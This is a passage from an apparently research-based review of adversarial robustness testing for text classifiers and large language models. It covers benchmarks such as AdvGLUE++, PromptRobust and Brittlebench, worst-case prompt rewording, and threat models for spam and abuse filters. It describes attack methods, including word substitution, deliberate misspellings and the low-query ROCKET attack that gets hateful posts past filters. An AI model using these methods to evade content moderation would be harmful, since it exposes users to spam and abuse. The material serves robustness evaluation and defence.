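Each example in a fixed set is the worst that an attack found for the surrogate models, which may not be the worst for the model being tested. TextFooler examples had to fool the surrogate BERT to pass the filter, so it got all of the filtered ones wrong. But the BERT in the results table, fine-tuned with a different random seed, got 42% of them right. A new TextFooler search against this second BERT would probably have found other substitutions that fooled it on many of the same texts.

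If its labels are valid, a fixed set therefore measures accuracy under a transfer attack, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy for the texts in the set. It isn't an upper bound for GLUE as a whole, because AdvGLUE leaves out every text for which the attacks found nothing that passed the filters. TextFooler produced a surviving example for only about 9% of the SST-2 sentences that a surrogate had labelled correctly. A model could score zero on these examples and still be robust to TextFooler on the other 91% of sentences. The fall from 93.16 to 41.69 thus reflects both the attacks and the selection of texts on which they worked.

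Selecting examples by transfer can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose, out of 100 texts, model A can be fooled on the same ten as the surrogates, and model B on thirty others. A set built from the surrogates' failures contains only the first ten. Model A scores 0% on it and model B 100%, although B is vulnerable on three times as many texts.

Wang and colleagues cite a similar objection from Bowman and Dahl, that a model could top the leaderboard simply by making different errors from the surrogates. They reply that their examples transfer widely. ELECTRA, which was not a surrogate, scored even lower than RoBERTa, which was the same type of model as one of the surrogates. This is good evidence that ELECTRA shares many of the surrogates' weaknesses. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a model with different weaknesses would still get an inflated score.

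A fixed set has practical advantages. Running a model on the whole AdvGLUE test set takes 4,978 queries, while the genetic search with TextFooler's filters needed an average of 3,226 for a single short review. Two laboratories can give a model the same texts and compare the results directly, with no risk that one ran a weaker search. The test also works on closed models that return only their answers. Humans have already checked the examples, so later users don't have to repeat that work.

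### AdvGLUE++ and stronger surrogates

By 2023 the surrogates were much weaker than the models people wanted to test. In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE without training them on its tasks. GPT-4 scored 78.41 with the best of three prompts and GPT-3.5 scored 67.37. The leading model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard scored 65.77.

GPT-4 scored 9.90 points lower on AdvGLUE than on the unaltered versions, while the leaderboard model's score fell by 26.89 points. Warning GPT-4 about adversarial typos and synonyms made almost no difference. Restructured and distracting sentences led to errors more often than changed words did, with average attack success rates of 31.61% and 19.79%, respectively. GPT-4 made no mistakes on the AddSent sentences.

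These results could mean that GPT-4 was more robust, or that it had different weaknesses from BERT and RoBERTa. To find stronger examples, the researchers ran the five word-changing attacks on Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, three newer models built from Meta's LLaMA, and called the resulting collection AdvGLUE++. The table shows the percentage of examples that each GPT model got right.

| Examples | Surrogate | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
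|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | BERT and RoBERTa | 67.37 | 78.18 |
| AdvGLUE++ | StableVicuna | 59.73 | 63.34 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Vicuna | 50.42 | 58.99 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Alpaca | 49.23 | 55.64 |

The score depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. On QQP, GPT-4's accuracy was 92.18% on the AdvGLUE examples, slightly higher than on the unaltered questions, but only 23.14% on the examples built against Alpaca.

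Some of that fall may come from wrong labels. The main description of AdvGLUE++ mentions no human check, and changing one word in a question can easily change its meaning. When annotators checked the word-changing attacks for the original AdvGLUE, they rejected about two-thirds of the QQP examples they saw. If a similar share of the new examples is invalid, a careful reader would also get a low score. GPT-4 did ten points better than GPT-3.5 on AdvGLUE's questions but slightly worse on the Alpaca questions, as one would expect if many of the labels were wrong. A human check of a few hundred examples would show whether they are.

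The set is still in use. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) measures how robust compressed language models are by comparing their accuracy on GLUE and AdvGLUE++. The invalid examples matter less in a comparison between versions of one model, because every version receives the same ones.

### Published answers and recent scores

AdvGLUE's developers originally published 738 examples to show the format and kept the test set hidden, so anyone who wanted an official score had to submit a model. On 25 January 2024, they announced on the AdvGLUE website that the test set was available with detailed annotations. The site's leaderboard has no entries after July 2022. Copies of the smaller public set are easy to find, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Adversarial GLUE* lists the download as about 203 kilobytes.

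Text from public websites often ends up in the training data of language models, a problem known as contamination. A model that has seen an altered sentence with its correct label may remember the answer, which raises its score without protecting it against new alterations. GPT-4's 2023 results predate the release of the test set, so contamination is less likely to have affected them than later results, although the original GLUE examples had already been public for years. A tester could look for contamination by running the same attacks on new source texts and comparing a model's accuracy on the old and new examples. Memorised answers help much less when an attack is rerun on each model, because each run creates new texts.

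*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent scores for a wide range of language models. It averages each model's accuracy on 576 AdvGLUE examples and on 38,054 AdvGLUE++ examples. The number of AdvGLUE examples suggests that they came from the smaller public set.

| Model | Average accuracy on both sets |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 77.2 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 75.2 |
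| GPT-5 mini | 71.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o | 62.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 56.9 |
| The same Llama model, trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs | 2.6 |

The paper's main tables label several of these simply "Gemini 3", "GPT-5" and "Claude-4.5", but its appendix shows that they are the smaller, cheaper versions. The researchers last tested the closed models in November and December 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

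Progress since 2023 looks modest. Averaging GPT-4's AdvGLUE score with its mean score on the three parts of AdvGLUE++ gives about 69, although the prompts and examples were not identical. Newer models may still have trouble with altered text, or they may be close to the highest score that the labels allow. The published average is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because it includes neither human scores nor the models' accuracy on the unaltered texts. Deniz and colleagues call AdvGLUE the "clean" condition when they compare it with AdvGLUE++, but both sets consist of adversarial examples.

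The missing baseline matters most for the last row. Deniz and colleagues argue that the score dropped from 56.9 to 2.6 because training the smaller model on R1's outputs left it brittle. They also found that its internal response to 50 adversarial prompts had almost nothing in common with the original Llama's. But most of these tasks have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would score close to 50. A score of 2.6 suggests that the model usually gave no answer the scoring program could recognise, perhaps because its reasoning ran past the limit of 2,048 tokens. If it failed in the same way on unaltered text, the result would not measure adversarial robustness.

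## Worst-case rewording of prompts for large language models

AdvGLUE alters the sentences that a model has to judge. The classifiers it first tested received only these sentences, because fine-tuning had already fixed their task. A large language model instead gets its task from the prompt, which contains an instruction such as "Decide whether this review is positive or negative" along with the review. One model can serve thousands of tasks this way, and different people will phrase the same request differently. Testers therefore began to vary the wording, spelling or layout of the prompt. Many use a short list of versions instead of a search, so they can run the model on every version and get the exact worst result for that list.

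The worst result can mean two things. HELM, a broad set of language-model tests that researchers at Stanford University published in 2022, applies several transformations to each example, such as adding typing errors, and keeps the worst result for that example. This is robust accuracy, with a short list as the perturbation set. Other tests score each version on the whole dataset and report the version with the lowest average. Let *cᵢⱼ* be 1 if the model answers example *i* correctly in version *j*, and 0 otherwise. For *n* examples,

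$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_j c_{ij} \;\le\; \min_j \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_{ij}$$

Suppose a model is tested on four questions and answers questions 1, 2 and 3 correctly with one wording and questions 2, 3 and 4 with another. It scores 75% with each wording, so its lowest average is 75%. It answers only questions 2 and 3 correctly with both wordings, so its robust accuracy is 50%. The lowest average matters to a developer who has to choose one instruction for everybody, while robust accuracy matters more when users write their own prompts.

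### PromptRobust and the shared instruction

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust* (first called PromptBench), searched for an instruction with a low average. Their attack edits the instruction *P*, leaves the examples alone, and tries to make the model's total error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta \in C} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L\big(f([P+\delta,\, x]),\, y\big)$$

Here *δ* is the edit, *C* is the set of permitted edits, and the model *f* receives the altered instruction followed by an example *x* from the dataset *D*. One bad instruction can lead to wrong answers on every example. Finding one takes a lot of computation because the search goes through the dataset about 100 times on average. The researchers therefore used samples from their 13 datasets.

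PromptBench adapts six existing attacks and adds a new one, which translates instructions from six other languages into English to imitate the phrasing of people from different countries. It reports each fall in performance as a share of the original score, so a drop from 80% to 60% counts as 25%.

| Attack | What it does to the instruction | Average fall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Replaces words | 33 |
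| TextFooler | Replaces words | 31 |
| Translation | Rephrases the whole instruction | 22 |
| TextBugger | Misspells words | 21 |
| DeepWordBug | Misspells words | 17 |
| CheckList | Adds random letters and digits | 12 |
| StressTest | Adds phrases such as "and true is true" | 11 |

Averaged over all attacks, performance fell by 69% for Vicuna, 51% for Llama 2, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure comes from a weaker test. Searching for instructions that would fool GPT-4 was too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues gave it the ones they had built against ChatGPT. Such instructions transferred poorly to other models. None of the seven attacks built against ChatGPT lowered the results of two smaller models, T5-large and UL2, by more than 8% on average. GPT-4 might therefore have done much worse against instructions chosen to fool it.

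At least 85% of participants in a validity check found the altered instructions acceptable. Zhu and colleagues wrote ten instructions of each type and attacked the three that scored best. This may slightly exaggerate the damage, because an instruction selected for its high score will tend to score lower after any change, even a harmless one.

### Eleven wordings of one request

People often write a request without separating the instruction from the material it applies to, so Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) varied whole requests in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They started with a condensed version of AlpacaEval, a collection of varied requests for testing chatbots. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and the researchers reviewed and revised every paraphrase by hand to make sure it kept the meaning and read naturally. Turning one version into another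 takes word edits equal to 72% of their length on average.

GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with its own answer to the same request and estimated the probability that the tested model's answer was better. A score of 50 means the two models are equally good. Cao and colleagues took the worst and best scores for each request across all eleven wordings, then averaged each over all requests, so the wording that gives the worst score can differ between requests.

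| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1, 2B | 16.3 | 15.3 | 4.4 | 36.6 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 17.5 | 20.0 | 5.4 | 39.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6 | 21.8 | 4.2 | 45.3 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 25.6 | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 27.5 | 24.0 | 4.8 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 1.1, 7B | 29.6 | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 32.2 | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

The largest Llama 2 model did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo when given the best wording of each request, but almost always lost to it when given the worst. One request asked whether an email with the subject "Dermatologists don't like her!" was spam. The 7B Llama 2 model classified the email as probably spam when asked to decide "on the basis of the subject", which scored 99, but as probably not spam when asked to "examine the email topic", which scored 0.05.

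The gap depends on the number of wordings tested, so scores from tests that use different numbers are not comparable. For the 70B model, the worst score averaged 21.0 with two wordings, 14.0 with five and 9.4 with eleven. Adding the eleventh wording still lowered the average by half a point, so 9.4 is an upper bound on the worst score over all fair rewordings.

Cao and colleagues found no good way to predict which wording would do worst. Earlier work had suggested that models do better on prompts with low perplexity, meaning prompts whose words the model can easily predict. In the Llama models, perplexity and performance had little or no correlation for about 45% of requests, and the remaining correlations were positive about as often as negative. A small network trained to pick the better of two wordings from the 7B model's internal states was right about half the time. They also showed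 models the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would help them more. The 70B model chose correctly 58.9% of the time, while the other three models they asked were close to 50%.

The wordings that worked badly differed from model to model. Cao and colleagues measured agreement between the models' rankings of the wordings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. They describe the Llama models' agreement as moderate, but with *k* models, random rankings give an expected *W* of 1/*k* rather than 0. The average correlation between two models' rankings is (*kW* − 1)/(*k* − 1).

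| Models compared | Kendall's *W* | Expected by chance | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama 2 models | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.16 |
| Two Gemma models | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral, 7B each | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.10 |
| All seven models | 0.238 | 0.143 | 0.11 |

Agreement on which wording is worst is weak across all the models, and hardly better within a family than between families. The two Gemma models had the same worst wording for 13% of requests, compared with 9% expected by chance.

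### Comparing rewordings with repeats

These results may mean that each model has its own weaknesses, so that a phrase that confuses one does not confuse another, or that much of the variation is random. A model that samples its answers will vary even on an identical prompt, and nobody could predict which of eleven random scores would be the lowest. The judge's verdicts may vary too. Cao and colleagues compared the wordings only with one another and gave no error bars, so their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

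The control is to compare the worst of the rewordings with the worst of as many repeats of one prompt. Consider two invented models:

- The first has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, however it is worded. It gets all eleven rewordings of a question right only 0.9¹¹ of the time, or about 31%. Eleven repeats of one wording also give 31%, so the wording makes no difference.
- The second always gives the same answer to the same prompt. For each question, it is right with ten wordings and wrong with the eleventh. Its worst-case score over the rewordings is 0%. Over eleven repeats of a randomly chosen wording, it is 91%.

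The two models have almost the same average accuracy, but only the second is sensitive to wording. It would be best to repeat the test with several wordings, because the original may be unusually easy or hard for the model.

Zhang and colleagues used repeated runs as a control in their pseudo-word test. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, instead removed the randomness by having their models choose the most probable token at every step, so that differences between the answers to five versions of a question come from the changes to the question. This takes less compute than repeating every prompt, but the results may not apply to a product that samples its answers.

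### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models with a wider range of changes. They used six collections of multiple-choice questions, including the general-knowledge exam MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA. Their changes to the prompts fall into four groups:

- *Word-level changes* add typing errors or extra spaces, delete common words, and split words or run them together.
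- *Padding* puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- *Augmentation* adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory rewording.
- *Paraphrasing* has GPT-4o change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or anything it likes.

The next table gives each model's accuracy on the original questions in percent, then how many percentage points that accuracy falls under the most damaging change in each group.

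| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
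| Llama 3.1, 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typing errors harmed GPT-5 the most, and runs of extra spaces harmed Claude the most. The default setting for typing errors gives each word a 50% chance of being misspelt, far more than in most people's typing. The results vary a lot between question collections. The 95% interval for GPT-5's loss from paraphrasing is 0.7 to 12.4 points.

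The maximum loss of about 21% given in the abstract is in percentage points. Putting quotation marks around the prompt cut the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, a loss of about half. When the prompt also included worked examples, accuracy with the quotation marks was 10.7%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to give its answer as a letter inside a particular tag, the only form the scoring program accepts. Some of the measured brittleness is therefore a failure to follow the answer format, which could break software but doesn't mean that the model misunderstood the question.

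The effects were sometimes much larger when models had to write out their answers. Word-level changes lowered Qwen 32B's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 37.2% to 0.9%. Models copied the broken words into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the programs then failed to run. Since a program needs exact names, splitting the words in a programming task may change the task.

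Romanou and colleagues also found that a single type of change altered the ranking of the six Qwen and Llama models in 63% of cases. This figure includes cases where only two models swapped places, and some of the models have nearly equal scores. For most changes, the rank correlation with the original order was between 0.80 and 0.91, while swapping two neighbours in a list of six gives a correlation of 0.94. Quotation marks and line breaks had a stronger effect, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63. Testing on more than one prompt format is therefore important when choosing between two models with similar scores, but most of these changes would not move a weak model to the top of the ranking.

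### Average losses and per-question minima

Paraphrasing appears nearly harmless in *Brittlebench*, whereas Cao and colleagues found very large gaps between paraphrases. The tasks and models differ, and so does the way the effect is calculated. Each loss in the table above compares two averages over collections of questions, and the worst case is the type of change with the lowest average. If a paraphrase makes 50 correct answers wrong and corrects 50 others, the average does not change.

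*perturber* (Tran, 2026) replaced words in science exam questions with words that people easily confuse with them, such as "there" for "their". Accuracy barely changed for any model, but about fifty of each model's answers changed. Tran took each model's answer to be the choice it assigned the highest probability, so the changes came from the wording and not from random sampling.

*Brittlebench* does contain some information about individual questions, because it splits the variance of the results into two parts. Let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* the question and *P* the version of the prompt:

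$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

Part of the variance in a model's correctness comes from some questions being harder than others, and the rest comes from answers that change with the wording. Suppose a model always gets one question right, always gets a second wrong, and gets a third right in half of its versions. The total variance is 0.25, and the changing answers to the third question contribute 0.083, or a third of the total.

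Wording accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. Romanou and colleagues call these figures upper bounds because they ran each prompt only once, so any random variation counts as an effect of wording. The share also depends on which changes are tested, since harsher ones would raise it. A large share need not mean a large loss of accuracy. For example, a model that answers every question correctly in nine out of ten versions has an average accuracy of 90%, yet all of its variance comes from wording.

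Combined with the average accuracy, however, the share puts a limit on the worst case. If *a* is the average accuracy over all versions and *V* is the part of the variance due to differences between questions, a standard result called the one-sided Chebyshev inequality gives

$$R \le \frac{V}{V + (1-a)^2}$$

where *R* is the robust accuracy over the tested versions. Take a model with an average accuracy of 75% and half of its variance due to wording. The total variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875, so *V* is about 0.094 and *R* is at most 60%. At least 15% of the questions are ones that the model gets right in some versions and wrong in others, beyond those needed to explain its average, and the true worst-case score could be much lower than 60%. Publishing the per-question minima would settle the matter, and anyone who has recorded every answer can calculate them without running the model again.

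### Defining the edits and checking their meaning

Two studies that both report losses from "typos" may have made different edits. Perçin and colleagues misspelt 10% or 25% of the words in a question with neighbouring-key errors, while *Brittlebench* gives every word an even chance of a typo. Tran's software addresses this inconsistency with fixed definitions of 68 changes in 11 families, from curly quotation marks to reordered list items. It applies one change at a time. The same text, settings and random seed always produce the same output, except when a language model does the rewriting. A tester can combine changes, but the order matters. Capitalising "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives "Helloworld".

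Tran also tested whether the changes preserve meaning, as many studies assume, by having a language model compare 313 pairs of original and altered texts. Because a judge would naturally approve a barely changed text, Tran also recorded how much of each text was edited. The judge found the same meaning in every pair altered by formatting or padding, but in 74% of pairs with word-level changes. The average for all changes meant to preserve meaning was 67%, compared with 15% for changes that deliberately added or altered content. The pairs came from only six texts, so the rates for individual families of changes are rough.

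*Brittlebench* reports a far higher rate, 99.8%, for four types of word-level change. Its judge, GPT-5, found that only five of 2,400 altered questions had lost information needed to reach the expected answer. Human experts who checked a smaller sample agreed with the judge 94% of the time. The two studies used different criteria. Misspelt or clumsy wording may slightly change a text's meaning without changing the correct answer, just as a poor synonym can damage a film review without reversing its verdict. *Brittlebench*'s criterion is more relevant to a test scored on correct answers. The five failures involved small but essential words. In a maths problem, for example, splitting "greater than" can destroy the comparison.

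### Scale, reasoning and other remedies

Larger models are not reliably more robust to rewording. In *Brittlebench*, the worst word-level change lowered the open models' accuracy by 7 to 9.5 points at every size from 4 to 70 billion parameters. The loss was proportionally larger for weaker models, at about 22% of the smallest Llama's accuracy and 11% of Llama 3.3's. Padding harmed the small Llama most, but it harmed the 8B Qwen more than the 4B version. Among the Llama 2 models that Cao and colleagues tested, the gap between the best and worst wordings widened from 38 points at 7B to 45 points at 70B, partly because the smallest model's accuracy was already too low to fall much further.

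Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly more robust to altered prompts. Three kinds of word-level change lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning and by 2.38 points with it. The altered prompts also made the reasoning worse, according to a GPT-5 judge. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning helped gpt-5.4 much more, but their pseudo-words did not change the question itself.

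Adding worked examples to the prompt has had mixed results. In *PromptRobust*, it reduced the average performance drop from about 33% to 21%. In *Brittlebench*, it reduced Llama 3.3's largest word-level drop from 7.5 to 6.2 points but increased Qwen 32B's from 7.5 to 18.3.

Cao and colleagues tried three other remedies on Llama 2. Letting the model rewrite the request before answering hurt performance, lowering the 70B model's worst score from 9.4 to 1.0. Training the models to give consistent answers to paraphrases changed the worst scores by less than two points. The third remedy, voting, averages the model's next-token probabilities over all eleven wordings to produce one answer. It gave the 70B model a score of 31.4, a little above its normal average of 29.2 and far above its worst score.

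That comparison favors voting, because giving all eleven wordings the same answer makes the worst-case score equal to the average. A real system would receive one wording and have to generate the others itself, so two users who worded the same request differently could still get different answers. Voting also multiplies the computation required, and it lowered the 13B model's score from an average of 24.0 to 17.3.

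A more recent approach corrects the prompt before the model answers it. *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model pairs of damaged and clean questions, and the model uses them to write an instruction for repairing new ones. A second automatically written instruction then guides the answer. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six sets of arithmetic problems. On unaltered problems, ordinary prompting scored 84.3%.

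| Change to the problem | Ordinary prompting | Chain of thought | Correction and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or shuffled letters | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Look-alike characters | 76.0 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Words out of order | 78.4 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| Words that sound the same | 72.2 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Irrelevant facts | 58.9 | 58.4 | 74.0 |

The method recovers most of the loss from every change except words out of order, though irrelevant facts still lower the score by about ten points. But its repair instruction comes from examples of the same five changes used in the test, and training on AddSent showed that such practice can do little to help with a different change. The comparison with 84.3% also favors the method, because a technique that improves arithmetic in general will look more robust even if damaged prompts lower its score just as much. On one set of problems, chain-of-thought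 prompting scored 96.3% on prompts with wrong letters, while ordinary prompting scored 90.5% on prompts without them. These results are again averages, with no worst case reported for each problem.

Supplying the relevant facts in the prompt can help models answer factual questions that contain typing errors. Perçin and colleagues found that such errors caused large losses in performance when models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered from memory. Putting the right documents in the prompt mostly reversed these losses when a tenth of the words were misspelt. However, a real system must first find those documents, and misspelt questions also led to worse search results. The errors affected search methods that compare text vectors more than methods that match keywords.

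## Do real attackers resemble the tests?

People usually misspell prompts by accident and don't pick the errors that do the most harm. Spammers choose their changes, but they can also do many things that the tests forbid. How much these differences matter depends on what the tester wants to learn.

A test needs an adversary who resembles a real attacker only if it is meant to predict security. A test that diagnoses what a model has learned, as AddSent did, is useful even if nobody ever attacks the model. A test that bounds failures under ordinary variation has to cover the changes users make, such as typing errors and rewordings.

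### What limits a real attacker?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most papers on defences had studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem. Well over fifty recent papers, mainly about images, had used much the same rules: the adversary receives an example drawn at random from the data and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues ask what particular attackers could do, and distinguish five kinds of constraint.

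| Constraint | Who chooses the starting point | What the attacker must achieve | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Someone else | Nobody can tell that the input has changed | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Someone else | The content stays the same | Streaming a pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | The input looks genuine to a person | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in an advertisement |
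| Content-constrained input | The attacker | The input delivers a particular kind of content | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Only the desired response from the system | Unlocking a stolen phone |

The pirate has to keep the boxing match watchable, but his viewers will tolerate a cropped picture or a large border. The spammer has even more freedom. He can write any message that carries his advertisement, rather than having to change a few words in a random email. He can also put the text inside an image, and if one version fails, he can start again with a different one.

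Most tests of text models fix the starting text and limit how much of it may change, so the adversary has less freedom than either of these attackers. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling case. A less noticeable change may give the attacker better deniability or keep the attack working for longer, but an attacker who can't find one can usually make a more obvious change instead.

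They therefore ask researchers who claim a security benefit to describe at least one real system that their rules apply to, and to consider whether the attacker has an easier option. Papers on image classifiers often imagine someone subtly altering a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars. Knocking the sign over is easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Carlini and colleagues also use the road-sign example, but concede in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

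Misspellings are easier to justify because real attackers have used them. Gilmer and colleagues praise work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who saw that spammers were deliberately misspelling words typical of spam and designed a filter to resist this tactic, though the filter still made mistakes.

### Attacking without changing anything

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the adversary submits ordinary inputs and hopes the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this attack more likely to succeed. For example, the interval training of Jia and colleagues greatly improved a film-review classifier's resistance to synonyms but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%. If an attacker can submit ten unaltered reviews and needs only one error, and errors are independent, the chance of success is 69% (1 − 0.89¹⁰) against the undefended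 classifier and 88% (1 − 0.81¹⁰) against the defended one.

This attacker would be satisfied with an error on any review. Someone who needs one particular message to get through gains less from a high error rate on other messages, and may do better by searching for an edit that makes the classifier get that message wrong. Which classifier is safer therefore depends on the attacker.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of this argument in a separate subsection. He says that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and that their total number is usually irrelevant. He thinks developers should weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack based on the conditions they expect. In one image-classification example, a defence was worth using only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs and used the kind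 of attack tested.

### Why a diagnostic test still needs a threat model

Gilmer and colleagues suggest presenting a test with no realistic attacker as a contribution to machine learning, not to security. Carlini and colleagues reply that such a test still needs a threat model, because its claims may not be falsifiable without one.

The claim that a classifier is "robust to misspellings" is testable only if the developer specifies which misspellings count. Otherwise, when someone finds a misspelling that fools the classifier, the developer can say he meant a different kind, or a critic can trivially refute the claim by scrambling every letter. The developer could, for example, allow one swap of adjacent internal letters per review and count any wrong label as a failure.

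The right threat model depends on the purpose of the test. In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask security papers to model a real adversary, and papers on worst-case variation to cover the range of changes that might occur. A test of ordinary typing errors can be useful even though no spammer would type that way, but it is a poor guide to what a spammer will do on purpose.

### Filters and the people behind the messages

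*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar case for text. Many papers had claimed to reveal security problems but tested sentiment classifiers, which few people have a reason to attack. These papers also tended to require that changes to the text be subtle. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) said that practical attacks must be "unperceivable" and preserve grammar and meaning. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still called imperceptibility necessary.

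Chen and colleagues point out that someone posting abuse mainly wants to get past the filter and be understood. Odd spelling doesn't prevent either. The poster learns only whether the post was accepted, while most research attacks use the model's confidence scores or gradients. The next table compares the poster's position with a spammer's and with the usual test.

| | Typical research attack | Spam or phishing | Abusive post |
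|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong label for a given text | The recipient reads the message and acts on it | Readers see the post and understand it |
| Starting text | Taken from a dataset | Written by the attacker | Written by the attacker |
| Do readers mind odd text? | The test often limits it | Often, because it arouses suspicion | Usually not, if the meaning is clear |
| Number of tries | Often hundreds or thousands per text | Limited by cost and by blocked accounts | Limited by blocked accounts |
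| Feedback | Scores, sometimes gradients | At best, delivered or filtered | Accepted or rejected |

Chen and colleagues accept that fluency helps with spam and fake news, but they rank it below evading the filter, preserving the harmful meaning and keeping the number of queries low. They would sacrifice fluency only when it conflicts with those goals. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, give more weight to human readers. A phishing email has to pass a filter and then persuade someone who may have been trained to look for bad grammar. Fake reviews also fail if customers can tell that a program wrote them.

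Tonni and colleagues treat suspicion as a matter of degree, whereas Morris and colleagues, in their non-suspicion test, asked judges only whether a text was real or altered. A film review that begins "gaced" instead of "graced" could just contain a typo. TextFooler's version of the same review, with "usa childish comedies" for "american teen comedies", looks much stranger. Yes-or-no judgements of a single text can also be unreliable, since half of the ten judges in the earlier experiment thought one unaltered review was computer-altered.

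*The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a later post about the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, goes further and says that a text attack is truly dangerous only if it deceives both people and algorithms. In that study, people asked to find the altered words identified about half of them. But the post's rule is too broad. It fits phishing, where a suspicious reader doesn't click, but not an insult with a misspelt word, which its target can still understand.

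### Attacks on security tasks

Chen and colleagues also built Advbench, a collection of ten datasets for security-related tasks, and a simple attack called ROCKET. ROCKET adds irrelevant words and makes random spelling changes, using methods they had seen in real user data and elsewhere. An attacker can use it without knowing anything about language processing and needs to see only the model's decisions. The table gives attack success rates in percent for one dataset from each of the five kinds of task, followed by the average number of queries.

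| Task | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | ROCKET | Queries, BERT-Attack | Queries, ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable news | 0.4 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 3,967 | 300 |
| Unverified product reviews | 9.0 | 43.0 | 38.7 | 1,625 | 219 |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 10.4 | 56.8 | 72.4 | 139 | 19 |
| Spam emails | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4,336 | 60 |
| Sensitive information in emails | 23.9 | 90.3 | 84.5 | 141 | 21 |

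Chen and colleagues consider ROCKET the better attack overall, judging by success, number of queries and preserved meaning together. BERT-Attack was more successful on three of the five tasks. ROCKET's clearest advantage is that it used between about a seventh and a seventieth as many queries.

The spam row is the most surprising. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler fooled BERT on 85% of film reviews, but here it succeeded on 0.2% of emails in the spam dataset. The models and settings differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that large suggests that success against a sentiment classifier doesn't reliably predict success against a spam filter. One reason for the gap may be that signs of spam appear throughout an email, as the *CERT-ED* results indicated.

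The low success rates show that these particular emails are hard to disguise with these edits. They don't show that real spam filters are safe. The emails come from an old public collection, and the classifier was trained on other emails from the same collection. The attacks also had to start from those emails, while a spammer can write something new.

### Misspellings from real users

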